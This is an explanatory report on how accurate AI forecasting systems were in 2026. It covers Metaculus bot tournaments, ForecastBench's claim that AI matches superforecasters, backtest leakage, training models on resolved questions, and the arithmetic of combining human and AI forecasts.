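In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt, mostly to compare language models. The prompt includes instructions to give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes and a scenario leading to each answer, along with advice to put extra weight on the status quo. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3 points per question on the peer score, which measures accuracy relative to the other participants. A bot using a DeepSeek model came twelfth with 5.9. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored only 8.6, so the exact order means little. Over the first four tournaments, though, the choice of model made the largest difference.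 Simple bots with frontier models, the most capable available at the time, repeatedly finished in the top five. In mid-2025 Metaculus described such bots as doing a single search, running one prompt five times and combining the answers.

In another experiment, Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but different search setups, and found that chance could explain the differences in their scores. The choice of search service did seem to matter in Bridgewater's tests, where changing it improved the Brier score by about 0.004, slightly more than letting agents follow up on what they had found. A difference that small might not have shown up in Metaculus's comparison.

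Metaculus also estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds beat their plain baselines by 5 to 11 points per question. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so that lead equals roughly six to twelve months of progress. But Metaculus chose these five because they had scored well, so part of their lead was probably luck, and a typical scaffold likely helps less. Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* argues, plausibly, that scaffolds now matter more than they did because most competitors already use frontier models. In spring 2026, none of Metaculus's own simple bots reached the top ten, for the first time.

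The survey evidence is weaker, because several practices associated with high scores in autumn 2025 were only weakly associated with scores a season later, or not at all.

| Practice | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Capping forecasts | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |

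In the spring survey, Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots and found none significantly correlated with score after correcting for the number of tests. Pushing forecasts away from 50% correlated at −0.30 with score, and combining several forecasts at −0.19. With only about 42 bots, Metaculus could easily have missed real effects. The negative correlation for combining forecasts is a poor reason to stop doing it, given the experiments and the arithmetic in its favour.

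Developers often cannot tell which features help their bots forecast. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 prize-winning builders and found that they frequently added complexity that did not help and tested their changes piecemeal. One builder in Metaculus's survey finished 20th in the autumn with a fairly simple bot, then fell to about 63rd after adding several features at once, including mathematical extremising and blending with the crowd's forecasts. Another builder began with 13 roles for language models, such as proponent and opponent, and ended with two models because the rest had added cost without a proportionate gain in accuracy.

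Even elaborate systems are cheap to run. In autumn 2025, the top 15 prize winners spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for the bottom half. At FutureSearch's price of $8, the finance ministry could repeat its question every week for a year for $416. Alexander expects a team of human superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

### Training on outcomes

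A scaffold leaves the language model unchanged, but developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the model to forecast. The model answers a question whose outcome the trainers know, a scoring rule turns the answer into a reward, and training makes the reasoning behind high-scoring answers more likely. No one has to write examples of good reasoning, but the method needs many resolved questions. Yes-or-no questions also give a noisy reward, because bad reasoning often leads to the right answer by luck.

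*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* instead uses questions with short written answers, such as who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine. A language model drafted 744,963 questions from 248,321 news articles dated June 2023 to April 2025. The researchers then removed invalid questions and hints about the answers, which left 52,183 questions. When they kept the hints in, training made the model worse at forecasting.

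The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward from the scoring rule is 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term disappears when the model reports q = p, so the model does best by reporting its honest probability, as it does under the ordinary Brier score. The first term also rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right, but this reward is tiny on hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right yields at most 0.0025 on average, which gives the model little reason to try unlikely answers. The researchers therefore added a reward for being correct. Rewarding correctness alone made the model's probabilities less well calibrated, because nothing penalized overconfidence.

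*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* applied this training to Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. The paper reports that, on questions from May to August 2025, the trained model was competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration.

Mantic tried reinforcement learning on a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with help from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a model-training service. In a backtest on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, the model's baseline score rose from 38.6 to 45.8. On this Metaculus scale, a forecaster who always says 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Metaculus reports that the trained model matched Gemini 3 Pro. It also reports that Foresight-32B, which the company Lightning Rod trained on outcomes, had a Brier score of 0.179 on a set of Metaculus questions,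 against 0.211 for the much larger Qwen3-235B without such training.

These gains show that training can make up for a model's smaller size, but none of the trained models clearly beat the best frontier models of the time. They may be more useful in an ensemble. Mantic found that its best four-model ensemble included its trained model alongside Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, because the trained model's errors differed from those of the other three.

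Scaffold developers also rely on past questions, because live ones take months to resolve. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that most of the work on its system used a set of resolved questions, with live tournaments as the final test.

### Mistakes and misleading agreement

A few large mistakes can outweigh many small improvements. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a unit error, and about 150 points by failing to answer ten others. Bots also rely on stale news or lack the latest value of the figure they are forecasting. Some treat an open question as settled and answer with near-certainty.

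Some of the 37 bot builders who gave accounts to Metaculus described more mundane failures. One added an expensive model that used up the daily budget in about four questions, and the bot then answered 50% to every question without warning. Another found that all of the bot's supposedly independent forecasters had made the same silly assumption about how a question would resolve. Averaging their forecasts could not correct the shared error, and their agreement made the answer look more reliable than it was.

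Alexander also put his question about halving respiratory infections to a second AI forecaster, from the company Preseen, which answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how an ambiguity in the wording was read. Both answers are close to FutureSearch's 7%, which makes it less likely that one of the AI systems made a gross error, such as misreading the date. The agreement is not evidence that 7% is about right, because all three forecasters could have read the same sources and started from the same history of failed vaccines. FutureSearch described the halving as an extremely high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". If AI greatly speeds up medical research before 2040, all three forecasts may turn out to be far too low for the same reason.

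## How accurate AI forecasters are on questions settled within months

The 7% forecast for respiratory infections can't be checked before 2040. To measure the accuracy of AI forecasters, researchers need hundreds of questions that resolve soon, and top human forecasters for comparison. FRI regularly runs such comparisons on ForecastBench, and Metaculus does so in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. On both, the best AI systems in 2026 were about as accurate as the human experts they were compared with, and there is little evidence that any of them is more accurate.

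### How ForecastBench keeps score

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions about events that have not yet happened. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) takes from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. FRI considers market questions in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because they often concern novel, one-off events. Dataset questions favour a machine that can look up a lot of data and work out base rates.

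Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so a plain Brier score would reward those who happened to get easy ones. FRI therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For dataset questions, it infers the difficulty from how other forecasters did. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Suppose the market price is 70%, a forecaster gives 80% and the event happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.09, so the adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market, and anyone who submitted that day's price would score zero.

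Since March 2026, FRI has published the results as a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √B) × 100,

where B is the Brier score. Always answering 50% gives B = 0.25 and an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. To convert an adjusted score, FRI first adds back the average difficulty of all the questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum user's analysis of the benchmark's code and data, works through the numbers for market questions in August. The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173 and the average difficulty was 0.0769, so B was 0.0596 and the index 75.6. The leading system, Cassi's, had an adjusted score of −0.0220 and an index of 76.6.

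Comparing the index across dates can be misleading because the average difficulty of the questions changes as more of them resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in April, superforecasters led the nearest AI entrant on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6. Their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed, but the pool of questions had become harder, which lowered the index for everyone. The April figures imply that the best AI entry was then about 0.002 less accurate than the market price. By August the best was 0.022 more accurate, so the AI systems had improved by much more than the published index suggests.

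### The parity claim

In July 2026 FRI announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its one-sided tests of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 14% of the time. That is too often to rule out equal accuracy, but it does not establish equal accuracy, because a system slightly worse than superforecasters could easily produce the same result.

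The superforecasters' overall score is also based on a small sample. Dominus counts 521 resolved dataset questions and only 57 resolved market questions. Because ForecastBench gives the two sets equal weight, each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question.

AI systems did better on the dataset half, where they had already matched superforecasters in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. FRI cautioned that there is a lot of overlap between many of the entries' confidence intervals, and that the evidence points to parity, not to AI being ahead.

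### Forecasts from July 2024

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts two years before the claim. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI is comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts made at a single point in time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its description of the human forecasts is fair. Thirty-nine superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. Superforecasters normally revise their forecasts as news arrives, and the experiments described in the first section found that teamwork improves accuracy.

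A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint about an earlier round of results. The commenter said FRI was comparing a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which usually beats most of the individuals in it. This complaint applies less to a system like Cassi's, which combines several models.

The age of the human forecasts matters less for market questions than for dataset questions, because FRI measures the superforecasters against 2024 market prices and AI systems against the prices on their own questions. The two margins are comparable if markets were equally accurate in both periods. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, which seems plausible given how much money has flowed into them, an AI system would need more skill to achieve the same margin. The mix of questions could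 also distort the comparison, since forecasters tend to gain more on the market where it is uncertain. When Dominus reweighted the results to allow for this, the superforecasters' score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Dataset questions have no market price to serve as a common reference, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that FRI acknowledges becomes less reliable every month.

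FRI has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. This would solve the problem of outdated forecasts, but Good Judgment fears that the format will stay the same. It would prefer a competition in which forecasters can update their forecasts, with different time horizons and questions nominated by decision-makers.

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test judgment about novel events. FRI's own examples include whether Lionel Messi will outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. A database could settle both, but that doesn't make them easy to forecast. A more serious problem is that, by Dominus's figures, half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so much of the benchmark measures how well forecasters handle questions that are already nearly decided. ForecastBench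 also has only yes-or-no questions, whereas Good Judgment says in a longer version of its April article that most of its client work involves several possible outcomes or a range of values.

### What the market price contributes

Each market question includes the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw this price too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

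Language models depend heavily on the market price when they are given it. FRI runs its own baseline models, which lack the tools of the tournament entries, both with and without the price. Dominus calculates that their typical score on market questions was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made their forecasts less accurate. In an earlier round, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment criticizes FRI's July announcement for not discussing whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly repeat the market price.

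Dominus compared the accuracy of 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with that of the market price. Dominus drew 2,000 random samples from each entry's questions and recalculated the score each time to see how much luck could have affected the entry's average. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate.

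The correction matters because, with 527 tests, some entries will appear to beat the market by chance. Even before the correction, 437 entries were clearly less accurate than the market. If the other 90 were exactly as accurate as the market, about two should appear to beat it by chance at the usual significance threshold. Two entries did appear to beat it, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

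Dominus argues that it is fair to look at these two without the correction, because FRI and Good Judgment had already singled them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the beginning, but less so for Cassi, which FRI named because it was at the top of the market leaderboard. The correction is meant to solve the problem created by choosing the best of several hundred entries and then testing it on largely the same questions.

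The test was also slightly harder than the article's summary implies. The scores compare the 442 with the price on the due date, ten days after the price "they were handed", which Dominus gives as the benchmark. On questions where both prices were available, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the one in the prompt. Some entries may therefore have beaten the price they saw but lost to the newer one. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) did no better than a forecaster who copied the older price.

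The analysis undermines the idea that a high score on market questions proves independent judgment about novel events, since a program that repeated the market price would outrank most of the entries. It does not establish that the leading systems copy the price, because an entry whose forecasts are close to the market's may have looked up the price or may have read the same news as the traders. It also does not refute FRI's claim of parity, since an AI system can be as accurate as superforecasters even though neither demonstrably beats the market.

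A government can read the price for free if a liquid market already covers its question. The finance ministry will probably have no such price, so it needs to know how well AI forecasters do without one. The baseline models' result of 51.5 is discouraging, but a system that can search for news would probably do better because it has much more information.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations cited market-based trackers as a main source. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they were certain of a cut and market prices implied a probability in the low 90s, in percent. That advantage is small, because a 92% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier penalty of only 0.0064.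 The Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers too few to show much about which forecasts are more accurate.

Results from people who bet against the market provide some contrary evidence. FutureSearch's portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi grew by 6% from $100,000 between June and September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. However, traders can skip questions on which they have no advantage, whereas ForecastBench's entrants have to answer every question, so a trader can profit without beating the market on average. The $1.94 million was also the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and a return ranked that high among all traders reflects a good deal of luck as well as skill.

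### Bots against Pro Forecasters

Metaculus's tournaments avoid the two main problems with ForecastBench's human baseline. The Pro Forecasters answer new questions each season at the same time as the bots, which cannot see the Pros' forecasts. The Pros can also read and discuss one another's forecasts, so the comparison includes some of the teamwork that Good Judgment found lacking in ForecastBench.

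Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* compares a team of ten Pros with a team of ten bots on 99 questions from early 2026, on subjects from petrol prices to whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing. The Pros had three days to forecast each question, and the bots had the last hour and a half of that time. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on 198 other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

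The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what actually happened. If the bots said 60%, the Pros said 66% and the event happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.66) = −9.5. If it did not happen, the teams had given its absence 40% and 34%, and the bots score +16.3. Zero means that the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it, since e^(−0.20) is 0.82. (For questions with numerical answers, the score compares probability densities instead.)

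| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' typical probability for the outcome, relative to Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
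| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 | 99.7% |

The bots did not visibly gain on the Pros in the first four seasons, then nearly closed the gap in less than a year. In July 2026, Good Judgment wrote that the Pros had been winning "by a large margin". That was out of date by September, when Metaculus published the spring result in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026).

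The Pros still scored higher in both 2026 seasons, but not significantly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer. The spring p-value of 0.247 is one-sided, equivalent to about 0.49 two-sided. The summer result isn't stronger evidence of equality despite its higher p-value, because the confidence interval that the p-value implies, shown in the table, is wider than the spring's. On the summer result alone, either team could be ahead by about six points.

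In spring, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win each question. The averages were close because the bots' wins tended to be larger. This may be because the Pros gave more confident forecasts, which were usually right but scored badly when wrong. The bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and better on numerical ones (+3.47), though Metaculus warns that the samples are small.

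Individual bots look weaker than the bot team. Pros took nine of the top ten places on the combined leaderboard in spring, and six of the top ten, including the first four, in summer. This comparison somewhat favors the Pros, because a Pro who has read nine colleagues' forecasts is drawing on the team's judgment, while a bot works alone until Metaculus combines its forecast with the others.

### The Metaculus Cup

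An AI system won the public Metaculus Cup on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

This looks like a clearer victory than anything in FutureEval, but the Cup has only about 50 questions a season, which leaves room for luck. Metaculus's spring leaderboard gives a rough idea of how much. Over 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a leading forecaster's average peer score was typically about ±7 points. With half as many questions, it would be about ±10 points. Only 4.8 points separated the first forecaster on that leaderboard from the tenth.

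Suppose one forecaster's true average score is 5 points per question better than a rival's. Over 50 questions, each forecaster's average has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 7 points if their luck is independent. The better forecaster would finish behind the rival in about one season in four. Rivals answer the same questions, so they share some of their luck and the real figure may be lower. But the Cup had hundreds of entrants, and the winner of such a large field probably benefited from luck as well as skill.

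The order can also change late in the season. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August bots held first, fourth and fifth place, and people held second and third. About two weeks later an AI system had taken second. Having three AI systems in the top five is better evidence than which one wins, because all three are less likely to have been lucky. A year earlier de Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with Preseen, had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

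Rankings against the whole field are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But most entrants had answered too few questions to compete. Among the 54 participants who had forecast more than 75% of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, in the lower half. These figures come from *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses.

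The best human forecasters don't necessarily enter the Cup, either. The Cup also rewards participants for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which probably helps bots that can check the news around the clock. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* nevertheless cites the Cup and ForecastBench as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans. FutureEval selects its human forecasters for their track records and has both humans and AI answer a larger set of questions. Its results support the claim that AI forecasters equal top humans, but not that they beat them.

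### Why backtests mislead

Developers often report results from backtests, which use questions whose outcomes they already know. Such tests can make a forecaster look much better than it is. A model may have learned the outcome in training if its training data run later than its developer believes. A search tool meant to return only old pages may return one that the publisher has since updated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* discusses these and other forms of leakage, and also warns that the choice of questions can reveal the answer.

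The last problem is that using only resolved questions can skew the answers in a backtest. Suppose that in October 2026 a developer collects questions from January that have already resolved. The original list contained 100 questions, each about whether a different leader would leave office before 2028. Twenty of those leaders have left, so their questions have resolved "yes". The other 80 can't resolve "no" until 2028, so the developer leaves them out, and every question of this type in the backtest has the answer "yes".

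One forecaster gave every leader a 90% chance of leaving, and another gave every leader a 20% chance. If the other 80 leaders all stay until 2028, the second forecast will match the share of leaders who left.

| Forecast for every leader | Brier score in the backtest (20 questions) | Brier score on all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The backtest makes the worse forecaster look almost perfect and the better one look terrible, even though no search result or training document has leaked the answers. The developer could avoid this by using only questions whose deadlines have passed, including those where the event did not happen.

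Even rare leaks through search can matter. In Bridgewater's tests, search lowered the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140 at best. Leaks alone would account for that improvement if the searches had revealed the outcomes of about 7% of the questions and the system had answered those perfectly. There is no evidence that this happened, and the company's live test independently suggests that search helps. But differences this small are reliable only if very few of the questions in a backtest are affected by leaks.

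Developers can reduce the risk of leakage by giving the AI system a stored copy of the web from before the question's date. The system then cannot read later pages, but it may still have learned the outcome in training, and the set of questions may still be biased. Developers can also rerun the same questions as often as they like, and a system adjusted many times to suit one set may do worse on the next. ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid leakage altogether by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Claims that AI systems match or beat people at forecasting should be based on tests of this kind.

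### Is there a ceiling near human performance?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance events that nobody can foresee, and they think good human forecasters are already close to the best accuracy possible.

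The results so far fit this prediction. AI systems improved quickly until they reached the level of top human forecasters, and no live test has yet found them clearly above it. But the results would also fit if AI systems were still improving and on course to surpass that level. The two 2026 seasons of FutureEval are too close together and too noisy to distinguish a plateau from continued progress.

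Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses indirect evidence on whether AI can go far beyond top human forecasters. Daniel Reeves, who expects a plateau, co-wrote a 2010 study comparing prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' errors were only about 3% smaller for sports and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings, which suggests that little predictable variation was left to find. The post argues that a small improvement can still be large compared with what is achievable. For sports, adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the market improved on that by another 0.4. Sports leagues also use salary caps and player drafts to keep results uncertain, so they may be a poor guide to other subjects. The post gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters.

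As with sports, forecasting accuracy could have a ceiling on some kinds of geopolitical question, but there could be plenty of room to improve on others. Parties in an election adjust their positions and spending to win over undecided voters, which can keep the contest close and hard to predict. Other questions, such as whether a government will ratify a treaty, may depend on documents that an AI system can read more thoroughly than any team of people.

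To refute the prediction, an AI system would have to beat a team of trained forecasters on new geopolitical questions. The forecasters could discuss and update their forecasts and use simple tools. The AI system's lead would have to last several seasons and be large enough to matter. If "meaningfully" meant five points on Metaculus's head-to-head score, the AI system would typically give the actual outcome a 63% chance when the team gave it 60%. A season as noisy as spring 2026 would detect such a lead about four times in five, but one as noisy as summer 2026 would detect it only about one time in three. Both seasons also covered many subjects besides geopolitics, so a fair test would need more geopolitical questions than either had. Neither winning the Metaculus Cup nor outscoring the superforecasters of July 2024, who worked mostly alone, would be enough.

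## People and AI systems forecasting together

If an AI forecaster and a team of people are about equally accurate, the two together might do better than either alone. The finance ministry could combine them in three ways. An official could consult an AI system and then state her own probability. A formula could average forecasts she and the AI system made separately. Or the AI system could make the forecast, and the official could review it and override it if necessary. Each arrangement can go wrong in its own way, so evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

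### Consulting an AI assistant

The best-known experiment on consultation dates from November 2023 and used a model that is now obsolete. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, analysed forecasts by 991 people of six numbers for the end of that year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Every participant had to use a chat assistant at least once. The researchers randomly assigned one of three:

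- GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions to follow the principles of good forecasting, such as starting from base rates.
- GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates.
- DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model, with instructions not to give forecasts at all.

People using the good GPT-4-Turbo assistant made errors 24% smaller on average than people using DaVinci-003, and people using the deliberately bad GPT-4-Turbo assistant made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two GPT-4-Turbo groups was not statistically significant.

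This is odd, because the bad assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked it directly about the migrants, its answer was 471% too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high. A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, seems to explain much of the result. The right answer was enormous, and some participants may have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. The bad assistant's users gave far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, but it is more plausible than the quality of advice making no difference.

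Even so, a gain of 29% from a deliberately bad assistant implies that much of the benefit came from something other than accurate forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. The assistant may also have helped people who had no idea of the answer by suggesting a number of roughly the right size. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because DaVinci-003 was both less capable and instructed not to forecast. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't establish that people forecast better with an assistant than without one.

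In a small pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had students and other adults in Berkeley discuss live Polymarket questions in teams of three and then forecast individually. Some participants worked without AI. Ming grouped those who had access to a language model by how they used it.

| Forecaster | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
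| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone | 4 | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people who checked their guesses did worse than if they had always answered 50%, which scores 0.25. Perhaps the AI made them more confident in bad guesses. But nine people is only the equivalent of three teams, and teammates had discussed the questions, so their scores are not independent. Ming also did not assign the styles, and those who reasoned back and forth scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have forecast well anyway.

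### The arithmetic of averaging

Averaging the official's forecast with the AI system's avoids the problems of conversation, because the two can forecast separately. It helps less the more often they make the same mistakes.

Suppose the two forecasters are equally accurate. Each is 10 percentage points too high on half of the questions and 10 points too low on the other half, so each has a mean squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 relative to the right probabilities. If the right probability for a question is 30% and both forecast 40%, their average is also 40%, so averaging doesn't reduce the error. If one forecasts 40% and the other 20%, the average is exactly right.

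| Questions on which both err in the same direction | Correlation of errors | Mean squared error of the average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.009 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.005 | 50% |

If two forecasters each have a mean squared error of B and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of their forecasts has a mean squared error of B(1 + r)/2.

When one forecaster is much better than the other, a simple average can be less accurate than the better forecaster alone, even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose an AI system is typically off by 10 percentage points and an official by 20. The simple average has a mean squared error of (0.01 + 0.04)/4 = 0.0125, which is worse than the AI system's 0.01. A weighted average that gives the official 20% has an error of 0.8² × 0.01 + 0.2² × 0.04 = 0.008, so the weaker forecaster can still improve the result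 if given the right weight.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a study led from the University of Michigan, found that adding human judgment made forecasts worse. The task was to predict which of 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025 would raise the most. Language models picked a winner from every possible pair, 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects.

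The ranking from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.74 with the final order. The best investor reached 0.45, and the managers together reached 0.19. When the researchers merged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation was 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. The researchers warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a firm adds human judgment as a final filter and makes a good forecast worse.

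A rough calculation suggests why the merger failed. With equal weights, the merged ranking would have scored only about 0.73 even if the investor's errors had been unrelated to Gemini's. A score of about 0.67 would be expected if the two rankings had a correlation of 0.58, the closest agreement between any investor and a top model. At that correlation, the investor's ranking would have added almost nothing to Gemini's, whatever the weights.

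The warning is plausible, but the study is a narrow test of it. With only 30 projects, a fall from 0.74 to 0.67 could easily be due to chance. The investors never saw Gemini's forecasts, so the study did not test consultation or review. Everyone worked from anonymous 500-word summaries written by GPT-5, and nobody could question the founders or try a prototype, so people may have lost an advantage they would otherwise have had.

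Overall accuracy also poorly predicted who would have invested well. The managers' five favourite projects raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's five raised 50%.

### When a weaker forecaster helps

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give a rule for deciding whether to add a second forecast to an existing one. For each resolved question, g is the existing forecast, f is the second forecast and y is the outcome. M is the average of (f − g)(g − y), the disagreement between the forecasts times the error of the existing one, and A is the average of (f − g)². If M is negative, the second forecast tends to be lower when the existing one is too high and higher when it is too low, so moving toward the second forecast helps. Moving a fraction −M/A of the distance reduces the Brier score the most, by M²/A.

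In the example above, the AI system's forecast is g and the official's is f. M is −0.01 and A is 0.05, so the formula moves the forecast 20% of the way from g to f and gains 0.002, the same improvement as before. The rule also implies that, with typical errors of 10 and 20 points, the official's forecast adds nothing once the correlation between the two forecasts' errors reaches 10/20, or 0.5.

Tiwari and colleagues applied the rule with the roles reversed, adding weak language models to stronger forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. Across 4,974 resolved questions, the best of four models had a Brier score 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Adding the models with suitable weights still improved those forecasts by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). Most of the benefit came on questions with few participants. The models' combined weight was about 20%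 for the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 3% for the quarter with the most. On Polymarket the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

These were backtests, so the models may have known some of the outcomes. On 1,173 later questions the gain was nearly as large, but the confidence interval included zero. The models had no search tools, and a system that could read the news might add more.

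The method leaves the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved. The ministry is unlikely to have that many resolved questions about AI-run attacks, so it would have to choose the weights without them. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) analyze when a forecaster in this position can be sure of gaining from an AI forecast. If she knows only that the AI forecast contains some minimum amount of information, she can be sure of a gain when its errors are unrelated to hers or tend to go in the opposite direction. The more similar their errors are, the better the AI system must be, or the worse she must be, to guarantee a gain. In the forecasting and social-science data that Byun and Wilder examined, human and AI errors were positively correlated. Asking the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation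 but did not reliably remove it.

### Reading the same AI-produced research

People and AI systems can make correlated errors because they read the same things. Suppose the official asks an AI system to summarise the evidence on cyberattacks, and the summary omits a recent improvement in hospitals' defences. If she and the AI forecaster both rely on it, both their forecasts will be too high. If relying on the same summary raised the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.8, averaging their forecasts would reduce the error by 10% instead of 50%.

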